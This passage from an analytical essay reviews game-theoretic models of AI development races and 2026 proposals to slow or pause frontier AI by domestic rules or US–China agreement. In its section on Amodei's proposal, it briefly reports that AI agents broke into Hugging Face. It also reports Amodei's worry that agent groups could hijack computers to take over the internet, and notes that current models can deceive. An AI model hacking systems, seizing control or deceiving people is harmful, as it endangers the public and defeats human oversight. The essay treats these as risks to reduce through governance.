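| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every column. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities also raises it, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a stronger reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.8 takes a 20 per cent risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.1 takes a 90 per cent risk. This matches the objection that a country with a small lead can't follow safety rules and stay ahead, but it also explains why a close race is so dangerous for the country that wins it.

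*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) applies similar reasoning to states building a dangerous military technology. Races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of victory. According to the paper, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close have more reason to take risks. An official estimate that China is eight months behind could therefore calm the race, while an estimate of two months could intensify it.

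*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower (the state that is behind) isn't very capable, the follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader. This result doesn't apply to a capable follower facing a bitter enemy, and many American politicians see China as such a follower.

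### A race that can be short or long

Armstrong and colleagues model the race as a single step, so their model can't show whether the length of the interval matters. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, make length their main variable. Two teams need W rounds of work to win a prize, B. In each round they also share market revenue, b, in proportion to their speed. A safe team pays c per round for precautions and moves at speed 1. A team that skips them moves at speed s and finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. In the main example, c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5 and B is 10,000.

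A race counts as short if the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than the revenue per round, and as long if it is much smaller. The classification therefore depends on the size of the prize relative to revenue as well as on how long the race lasts. For example, a prize worth ten years of ordinary revenue is about 13 times the revenue earned during a nine-month race, but only equal to the revenue earned during a ten-year race.

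In a short race, revenue and the cost of precautions hardly matter. The table shows what a team earns per round, in units of B/W, if unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast and have a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Team is unsafe | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe teams split the prize and earn 0.5 each per round. An unsafe team always beats a safe one, which earns nothing. The unsafe team wins in two thirds of the time a safe team would need, which raises the prize's value from 1 to 1.5 per round, but it has only a 40 per cent chance of keeping the prize, so it earns 0.6 on average. Two unsafe teams earn 0.3 each. A team therefore earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but both teams would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

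For other values of p and s, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if ½ is more than (1 − p) × s/2, which means:

p > 1 − 1/s

With s at 1.5, the threshold is 33 per cent. To find out which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues let teams copy whoever earns more, with occasional mistakes and experiments. Safe play has the advantage if its earnings against both kinds of rival add up to more than those of unsafe play. In a short race, this means that ½ + 0 must be more than (1 − p) × (s + s/2), or:

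p > 1 − 1/(3s)

That threshold is 78 per cent. Below a 33 per cent risk of disaster, teams cut corners and are better off for it. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they cut corners and are worse off. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without any rule. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 94 per cent, because a single unsafe team can beat all the careful ones.

In a long race, the prize hardly matters compared with the revenue teams earn along the way. If nobody checks on them, two safe teams each earn b/2 − c, or 1 per round, and two unsafe teams each earn 2 × (1 − p), where p is the risk. Both teams therefore do better if both play safe once the risk exceeds 50 per cent. Speed doesn't affect this threshold, because two equally fast teams still split the market evenly.

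### Why a blanket rule can backfire

Han and colleagues conclude that, in a short race, a rule against unsafe play helps only when the risk of disaster is in a middle range, from 33 to 78 per cent in their example. At higher risks the rule is redundant, and at lower risks it delays the prize to prevent a disaster that was fairly unlikely.

In a long race, the problem can be too much caution. Suppose an inspector catches an unsafe team in half of the rounds, and the team earns nothing in those rounds. Two unsafe teams then earn 1.5 × (1 − p) each, which is still more than two safe teams earn if the risk is below 33 per cent. But a safe team facing an unsafe rival now earns 1.8 per round, because it gets the whole market whenever the inspector catches the rival. Adding up each strategy's earnings as before gives 2.8 for safe play and 2.7 × (1 − p) for unsafe play. Safe play therefore spreads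 even if the risk is zero, when precautions only cut everyone's income by a third. In this range, Han and colleagues would loosen the monitoring and encourage risk-taking.

They also find excess caution without an inspector, but that result is less convincing. It comes from teams that start safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a long, unmonitored race, this strategy beats unsafe play once the risk of disaster exceeds 25 per cent, although everyone does better with unsafe play until the risk reaches 50 per cent. But the payoff formula leaves out the risk a copying team takes in the rounds when it is unsafe. Including that risk raises the threshold to 50 per cent, and the excess caution disappears.

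The thresholds depend heavily on how much precautions reduce a team's revenue and speed. In the example, precautions take half of a safe team's revenue, and skipping them makes a team 50 per cent faster. Alexander puts the burden of American safety rules at 1 or 2 per cent. If skipping precautions made a team only 2 per cent faster, the short-race thresholds would be 2 and 67 per cent. If precautions took 2 per cent of revenue, the long-race threshold without an inspector would be 2 per cent. On those figures, a rule would backfire only if the risk of disaster was below about 2 per cent. A rule that delayed developers for months would be more like the original example.

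Two other assumptions favour unsafe play. First, the model measures earnings per round, which rewards finishing early. This suits companies that move on to another product after winning a race, but not a superintelligence that someone builds only once. If only the total size of the prize mattered, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero. Second, the model assumes that a safe team gets nothing if its unsafe rival wins the race and then suffers a disaster. If the safe team got the prize instead, safe play would have the advantage in a short race at risks above 54 per cent, rather than 78 per cent. Han and colleagues also test a version in which a disaster hurts both teams, and the short-race thresholds stay the same, but neither version counts losses to the public.

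In this race, too, everyone starts level. Suppose instead that a careful leader is six months ahead of an unsafe follower that progresses 1.5 times as fast, and that both speeds are constant. If the leader needs nine months to get from human-level to superhuman AI, the follower gains three months and the leader still wins. The follower gains six months and draws level if the leader needs 18, and gains 12 and wins by six months if the leader needs 36. The same proportional advantage in speed therefore threatens a leader more when the interval is long. A follower only 2 per cent faster would gain about 11 days over 18 months.

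### How people play the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a similar game. Unsafe development moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more each round, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

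The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict their choices either. In later, exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, though this effect wasn't statistically significant in every version of the analysis.

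If governments behave the same way, telling them that AI is dangerous may do less to slow a race than convincing them that their rival isn't cutting corners on safety. But a government has advisers, months to decide and much more to lose than a player in an experiment, so the result is only suggestive. The experiment also didn't vary the competition, so it can't show how much more cautiously people would have played without a rival.

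### Laboratories that share a danger

Gan's model concerns companies in one country, whose mistakes endanger each other. Gan has three laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. Capability rises according to the equation introduced earlier. The hazard, or danger per month, is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is the capability index, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. h(F) is the danger of using a model of that capability, and it lasts as long as the model is in use. k(F) × pace is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slowing down gives S time to grow before the most capable models arrive, but it also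 keeps each model along the way in use for longer.

The total hazard over the whole interval is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, the chance is 75 per cent, so H is 1.39. The "value of a month" is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. For labs at full speed it is 0.083 (8.3 per cent), so a month's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

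A lab that arrives a month later loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the payoff comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because a rival becomes more likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75 per cent. But the lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two thirds fall on its rivals. It will therefore accept the delay only if the month is worth at least three times 2.75 per cent, or about 8.3 per cent. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three labs, no lab gains on another, and the labs together bear all the danger, so they accept a month's delay if it is worth just 0.25 per cent.

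The table gives the results, including two hypothetical cases that each remove one of the forces behind the race. The interval in the third row comes from applying Gan's arrival formula to his research share.

| | Research share of computing power | Interval | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps a lab win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
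| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing the contest for the prize lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If the labs already count all the danger they add, removing the contest lowers the chance by only 27 points, or 39 per cent of the improvement. These two shares average 65 per cent. The contest matters less if AI is less dangerous, and the average falls to 44 per cent when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent.

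The model doesn't show that the prize drives real companies, because Gan takes the 50 per cent research share as an input and adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs in the model choose it. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the model's other forces can't explain, which might really be national pride or a founder's ambition.

The 69-month figure also depends on computing power doubling every six months for almost six years, which would multiply it about 2,900 times. By then, 0.06 per cent of a lab's computing power would be more than all it had at the start. If chips became scarce, a lab that devoted so small a share to research would take far longer to reach superhuman AI.

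The last row is the most useful for a country worried about China. The full common rule adds 51 months to the interval, but the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need only about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Limiting the delay to 12 months still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, about 40 per cent of the full improvement. If Gan's assumptions about safety research are roughly right, a domestic rule could reduce the danger a good deal without using more time than the lead allows. But the laboratories in Gan's model have no foreign competitor. The 12-month limit comes from the AI Futures Project's estimate, and it would shrink if the follower sped up in response to the delay.

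Adding labs makes the race riskier in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and both faster and riskier in Gan's. In Gan's model, going from two labs to four shortens the race from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 per cent. A merger might therefore slow the race, but it would also leave one company with more power.

### Shorter and longer intervals

In an appendix, Gan tries intervals from nine to 36 months at full speed, which means putting half of all computing power into research. Labs that choose a larger share finish sooner. For every interval in the table, a head start helps a lab win the prize by the same amount.

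| Full-speed interval | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research share, racing | 95% | 95% | 50% | 37% | 33% |
| Interval, racing | 7.0 months | 9.4 months | 18.0 months | 26.0 months | 39.2 months |
| Chance of catastrophe, racing | 77% | 79% | 75% | 70% | 66% |
| Interval, common rule | 63 months | 65 months | 69 months | 74 months | 84 months |
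| Chance of catastrophe, common rule | 9.8% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 3.8% |

Labs race hardest when the interval is short. Gan keeps the full-speed chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent for every interval, so a shorter interval spreads the same danger over fewer months and makes waiting at any level of capability more dangerous. At the 50 per cent research share, a month's delay lowers H by about 11 percentage points through extra safety knowledge, whatever the interval. The extra month of exposure raises H by 2.6 points in the 18-month case and 6.4 in the nine-month case, so the net value of a month's delay falls from 8.3 to 4.6 per cent.

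This also explains why the model can't reproduce labs that put half their computing power into research when the interval is shorter than about 13 months. In the nine-month case, the value of a month peaks at a research share of 16 per cent and falls beyond that. A lab whose rivals had chosen 50 per cent would then do better by either slowing almost to a stop or racing as fast as possible, so 50 per cent is never its best choice, however strong the contest. The 9- and 12-month columns show that labs still race, but they do so as fast as possible.

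The common rule adds between 48 and 54 months to the full-speed interval in every column, because safety research takes about as long whether capability would have arrived quickly or slowly. A longer interval therefore only slightly reduces how many months the ideal rule would take from a country's lead. This follows from Gan's assumption that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate. If better models sped up safety research, as they do capability research, later months would produce more safety knowledge and the ideal delay could be very different.

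### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, but it leaves open that these steps could later become law.

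Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race in his model, because it sets no limit on speed. Each lab still chooses its own research share, gains as much as before by arriving early, and bears only a third of the danger it adds. A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. A law requiring the same four steps would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

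The audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised this work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, or to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed. Without that limit, the racing labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster. They would raise their research share to 75 per cent and, by Gan's arrival formula, reach superhuman AI in about 15.8 months instead of 18.

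That speed-up is probably too large. The labs would be spending 25 per cent of their computing power on safety and 75 per cent on capability research, with none left for customers. This is possible only because the model leaves out revenue from services. But even if the labs responded less strongly, the safety measure would not slow the country in a race with China, though this also limits how much danger the measure can remove.

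Gan finds that labs would also slow down if they all immediately published what they learned about making models more capable. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each would take full account of the shared danger its research added to. Foreign rivals could read the findings too, which his model leaves out. If China gets most of its progress from American work, as Gan assumes in his other paper, this would hurt the US in competition more than any other way of slowing American companies, because it would give away the American lead.

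### Slowing down without a common rule

In Gan's model, labs choose one speed and keep it. Real companies can watch each other and respond, and Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that this may let them slow down without a regulator. In their model, two firms can change speed at any moment, from 0 to 1. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed, g, which is below the firms' maximum. A disaster could end both firms' profits, but only if at least one firm goes above the threshold. Progress raises a firm's own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β.

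The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of danger that would harm the firms as much as racing ahead from the threshold forever. If it is below (1 − g) × (α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold won't stay there permanently, because the danger is too small to deter them. If it is above (1 − g) × α, staying at the threshold is an equilibrium and always racing is not. Between the two levels, both are equilibria, so the firms may race or hold back depending on what each expects of the other.

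In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level and both keep to the threshold, each earns 0.40 for every unit of its initial profit rate. If both race, each earns 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down for a while, against a rival that races whatever happens, earns 0.340. Both firms would therefore gain about 16 per cent by slowing down together, but neither can get that gain by slowing down alone.

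Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the middle range would run from 0.1 to 0.2, and a constant hazard of 0.9 would be far too high for permanent racing. Besides limiting capability research, a country could therefore slow the race by paying for safety research that every company can use.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models. A firm that breaks an understanding not to race can build up a lead in the months before it releases a new model and its rival notices. In the middle range of danger, as long as the danger never becomes too great, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. Above that range, restraint lasts however long the delay is, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm that isn't caught. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that when the danger is high, firms want to stop only if their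 rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

Existing laws do little to show a company how far its rivals have got. California's quarterly summaries of the risks from internal models go to the state, not to competitors. Publishing more might reassure competitors that nobody was secretly racing, but a detailed report could also help Chinese developers.

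Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, though the players in their model are firms that care only about profit. A disaster would cause a firm to lose its future profits, but a government would also lose citizens, which should make it more willing to slow down. However, a government may fear defeat more than a company fears losing customers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The winner's advantage can range from nothing to everything, and superintelligence may turn out to be impossible. A confident frontrunner might race if it knew superintelligence was possible, but the doubt means neither side can be certain of victory, which strengthens the case for a pause.

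### What the models leave out

None of these models includes alliances. The United States depends on Taiwan for many of its advanced chips, so its lead depends partly on another government. An ally could share computing power with a leading country that had slowed down, or it could refuse to adopt that country's rules and attract its companies. The models can represent a merger of allied projects as a smaller number of teams, which usually lowers the risk. But they can't predict which allies would join, or whether an American-led alliance would frighten China into racing harder.

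These models also treat each country or company as one player with fixed aims. But American politicians and company heads disagree about slowing down, so a rival can't easily tell whether American restraint will last beyond the next election. Even if both governments would gain by slowing down together, either could reasonably refuse because it doubts the other can keep its word.

People who study the race through role-play find more uncertainty than the mathematical models include. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which players can try almost any action they can think of. Its facilitators heard a wide range of views about how progress towards advanced AI might unfold, and they alternated between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. Such a game can reveal moves that a model omits, but it can't show how likely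 a real government is to make them.

The players in Gan's and Han's models also know how long the race will be. A government has to guess, and Gan's arrival formula gives an idea of how much a wrong guess would change the delay its rules cause. Suppose a government wants to delay its companies by 12 months, the time it thinks China would need to catch up. If it expects a nine-month interval, it has to limit capability research to 4.2 per cent of their computing power. If the interval turns out to be 36 months, the same limit causes a delay of about 20 months, far longer than the government thought China would need. If it expects 36 months, it sets the limit at 10.9 per cent, and if the interval turns out to be nine months, the delay is less than seven months.

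## Slowing down alone or by agreement

Several proposals from 2026 would have the United States use part of its lead over China to make AI safer. If the United States slows down alone, its lead limits how much time it can take. If China slows down too, both can take longer, but each needs to know that the other is keeping to the agreement.

In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi stresses that they asked for preparations, not for a change of pace now.

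### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow down, though not to halt training. One reason he gives is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other is that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

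He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers would have learned little from the models of that time, which were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Today's models do both, which makes them worth studying.

His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced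 chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation.

Whether America could take an extra year or two alone depends on how much research China can do for itself. Under Gan's arrival formula, a company would have to cut capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its computing power to add 12 months to an 18-month interval, and to 1.6 per cent to add 24 months. Both shares are above the 0.86 per cent needed to keep the leader ahead in his main case, but the minimum rises to 5 per cent if China has a tenth of America's computing power. In that case, the longest delay that is sure to keep America ahead is about 11 months for a nine-month interval, 15 months for an 18-month one and 18 months for a 36-month one. One extra year is therefore plausible in most cases, but two would probably require China to slow down as well.

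### Four ways to slow American companies

In August, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways the US government could slow AI development without waiting for China. The simplest is a pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until something better is ready.

The second method is to split computing power as described earlier, with at least 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 per cent. A company that used it for capability research would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use.

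The third method bars companies from using their newest models for AI research. They might be limited to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule slows progress most when takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect it to put a country at little disadvantage.

The last method is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate the chance that its work causes a catastrophe, and the government would require the company to keep that chance below a limit. In August, the AI Futures Project considered this the ideal method if the government could carry it out well, because it slows companies only where slowing reduces danger. It also rewards them for using safer but less efficient designs.

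The forecasters illustrate the ceiling with an 18-month interval and a 75 per cent chance that AI permanently takes over at full speed. They estimate that the ceiling could reduce this chance to about 40 per cent while keeping America ahead of China. They put the average risk at roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three leading companies. Over 18 months that gives a total of about 42 per cent, close to their estimate. If the slowdown extends the interval to 30 months, the total rises to about 60 per cent, and keeping it at 40 would require a monthly average of about 0.6 per cent per company. Both the 75 and the 40 per cent are judgements made for the sake of example.

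The forecasters now favour a different method, capping research computing power. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* on 1 December, Lifland (2026) preferred such caps to rules that block models at certain capability levels unless safety also improves. The August post had already listed weaknesses of the risk ceiling: it needs accurate assessors, companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked.

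Lifland was responding to a second essay by Amodei, which proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland estimated that this would delay top-expert-dominating AI by about 3.5 to 5 months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. The total delay is longer than a single waiting period because companies would have to wait repeatedly. Anthropic's own experiment with a 14-day wait would cause a delay of about four weeks if the company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The number of days in a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much of a lead it uses up.

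### The objection about China

TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes Trump saying that the United States is "leading China on AI" and reports that he wants to keep it that way. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that calls for a slowdown have little effect while the world's two major economic and military powers have enormous incentives to continue.

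Beijing rejected the idea too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The export controls in Amodei's plan lengthen the American lead, which makes it safer to slow down, but they also make his offer to cooperate look like part of an effort to contain China.

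The AI Futures Project argues that China would need about a year to catch up, so America can slow down for a while and speed up again if its lead gets too small. The forecasters think that, with current security, Chinese spies could obtain superhuman AI right after American companies built it. If companies improved their security while they slowed down, America might end up with a larger lead than if it had raced.

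The security argument is the strongest part of this reply, because theft can erase a lead that took months to build. Speeding up again is harder, because the government would have to know how capable China's unreleased models were, and companies would have to restart research before China caught up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reads this as an objection to America pausing without China, but thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei believes and that the risk from China is manageable.

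Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long safety research will take. He doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with confidence how to build superintelligence safely. He expects this to require many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would have America go as slowly as it could without losing.

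### What happens when the leader slows down alone

Gan tests several ways for the leader to slow down while the follower races. The follower is six months behind, is half as productive at safety research and never responds to the leader's actions. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe caused by either country. The middle column assumes that the danger from both programmes ends when the first country finishes, and the last assumes that both programmes continue until they finish.

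| What the leader does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both programmes finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves research computing power to safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Cuts capability research to 5% and raises safety research to 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Raises safety research to 25% without cutting capability research | 57% | 99% |
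| Does research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Keeps monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 99% |

A 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent if companies move their chips to safety research, but only to 71 per cent if they use them to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's stopgap. A pause much longer than 12 months would let the follower overtake.

The last two rules reduce the risk of catastrophe only if no rival is racing. Without a rival, the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75 to 68 per cent when it does research with older models, and to 65 per cent when it keeps its risk below a ceiling. When the follower is racing, the same rules raise the world's total risk from 80 per cent to 87 and 97 per cent respectively.

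Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the interval, when its models are most capable. The follower keeps advancing, so two very capable and dangerous programmes exist side by side for longer. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the chance of catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percentage points, while the leader's falls only from 67 to 49. The leader still finishes first, but at one point the follower is a month and a half from catching up.

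This conflicts with the August post, which recommended slowing down late in the interval because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's model leaves out that benefit. His ceiling also stays fixed, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax it if China sped up. The 97 per cent is therefore too pessimistic for a ceiling that officials can adjust. But if they relaxed it whenever China got close, it would offer little protection in the last few months, when the danger is greatest.

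The last column shows a greater problem for any country that slows down alone. If the follower carries on after the leader finishes, the 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent chance of catastrophe, because most of the danger comes from the follower. That chance falls to 62 per cent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 47 per cent if the follower keeps its weaker programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. The leader could therefore reduce the danger by sharing safety research with the follower, as long as the research didn't also improve the follower's capabilities.

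Better protection against copying would also help. If the leader halved the rate at which its work reached the follower, it could pause for 15 months instead of 12 and reduce the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 18 per cent, provided the danger ended with the first arrival.

### A pause in a longer interval

If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the best time for a country to pause alone is near month 15, not at the start. The pause still lasts about 12 months, but the chance of catastrophe afterwards is 49 per cent instead of 29 per cent.

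New chips make up for much of an early pause. Under Gan's arrival formula, a 12-month pause at the start delays superhuman AI by about five months in an 18-month interval but by only two in a 36-month one, so it adds little time for safety research in the longer interval. Starting the pause near month 15 in the longer interval raises the delay to about four and a half months. But if the leader waits too long, it will hold more dangerous models throughout the pause.

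A longer interval doesn't make pausing alone more effective. The leader has more time to prepare, but the follower still needs only about 12 months to catch up, and the leader has to spread its safety effort over a longer period of development.

An agreement removes that limit. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 27 per cent, only slightly lower than the 29 per cent for a lone pause of the same length. The agreement helps by allowing a longer pause. The table assumes that both countries keep their word and that the danger ends with the first arrival.

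| | 18-month interval | 36-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Best lone pause, about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2% | 10% |

If both programmes run to completion after a 24-month pause, the chance is still 79 per cent in the 18-month case. So an agreement also has to cover what happens when the pause ends.

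### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Its recommended course, Plan A, delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. According to hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, each country declares its computing power and the whole world temporarily stops new training runs, though existing models can keep serving customers. After long negotiations, training resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which requires companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. Gan writes that the two countries pause again in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts,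 and restart in 2040.

Plan A depends on knowing where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* argues that controlling new chips would be easy, because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. All are in the United States, China or places that the two governments heavily influence. The governments would allow sales only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. Finding existing chips would be slightly harder. They would all have to go to secure data centres that both countries could audit.

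Plan A also addresses the risk from chips that pile up during a slowdown. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use them all at once, and takeoff might be extremely fast. The plan therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction". Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that the two sides would place or design large data centres so that they could be disabled or destroyed if the agreement failed. Governments would also limit how quickly anyone could add computing power and robots, and would auction permits for them.

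Some critics dismiss the danger that Plan A is meant to prevent. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. A reader of the AI Futures Project objected to the plan's assumption that by 2028, political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence between America and China. The reader thought most politicians would find that idea absurd, and that if they did accept it, they might take over the AI companies instead of leaving such a dangerous technology in private hands.

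### When does cheating pay?

Gan uses game theory to study how long two governments would support a pause. In the model, both stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between the two countries stays the same. Each pays for inspectors. Either country can secretly restart capability research, and if the inspectors find out in time, the other restarts too and the two race.

He gives each outcome a value, which is the same for both countries:

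- A country that cheats and isn't caught in time gets 3.2.
- If both countries keep to the pause, each gets 2.5.
- If they race, each gets 1.0.
- A country that keeps waiting while its rival advances gets 0.6.

Each country does better when both pause than when both race, but does best if it cheats while the other pauses. Compared with keeping to the pause, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if nobody finds out in time and loses 1.5 if somebody does. Cheating therefore has no expected benefit once the chance of being found out in time reaches about 32 per cent (0.7/2.2).

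The chance of discovery depends on how closely inspectors watch and how long they have. If they make discoveries at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which it can still respond, the chance that they find out in time is:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−m × w)

The chance of detecting a secret programme before the follower catches up reaches 32 per cent when m × w is 0.383, where m is the monthly detection rate and w is the number of months the follower needs. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, a secret programme would go undiscovered for 31 months on average. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, or 0.86. Both countries are willing to accept this because the pause is worth 1.5 more than a race.

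As the time to respond gets shorter, m has to rise. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 when w falls to 6.9 months. If w is any shorter, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for them.

### More chips leave less time to respond

The time to respond shrinks because both countries keep installing chips during the pause. A follower that cheats two years into the pause has the same distance to cover as one that cheats on the first day, but 16 times as much computing power, which makes its own research four times as fast in Gan's model. Copying doesn't speed up in this way, so a follower that mostly copies gains less. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 over those two years.

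| Months into the pause | Time to respond | Cost of monitoring | Gain from the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Support for the pause ends near month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. The two countries' models are still as far apart as they were on the first day, so nothing visible has changed.

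Doubling the full-speed interval to 36 months moves this date only to month 19.1, because Gan assumes that at the start of the pause the follower still needs 12 months to catch up, and that chips accumulate at the same rate. After two years, the catch-up time is 5.8 months instead of 5.7. The length of the interval therefore greatly affects how much danger a pause removes but hardly affects how long governments would support the pause.

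### What the date depends on

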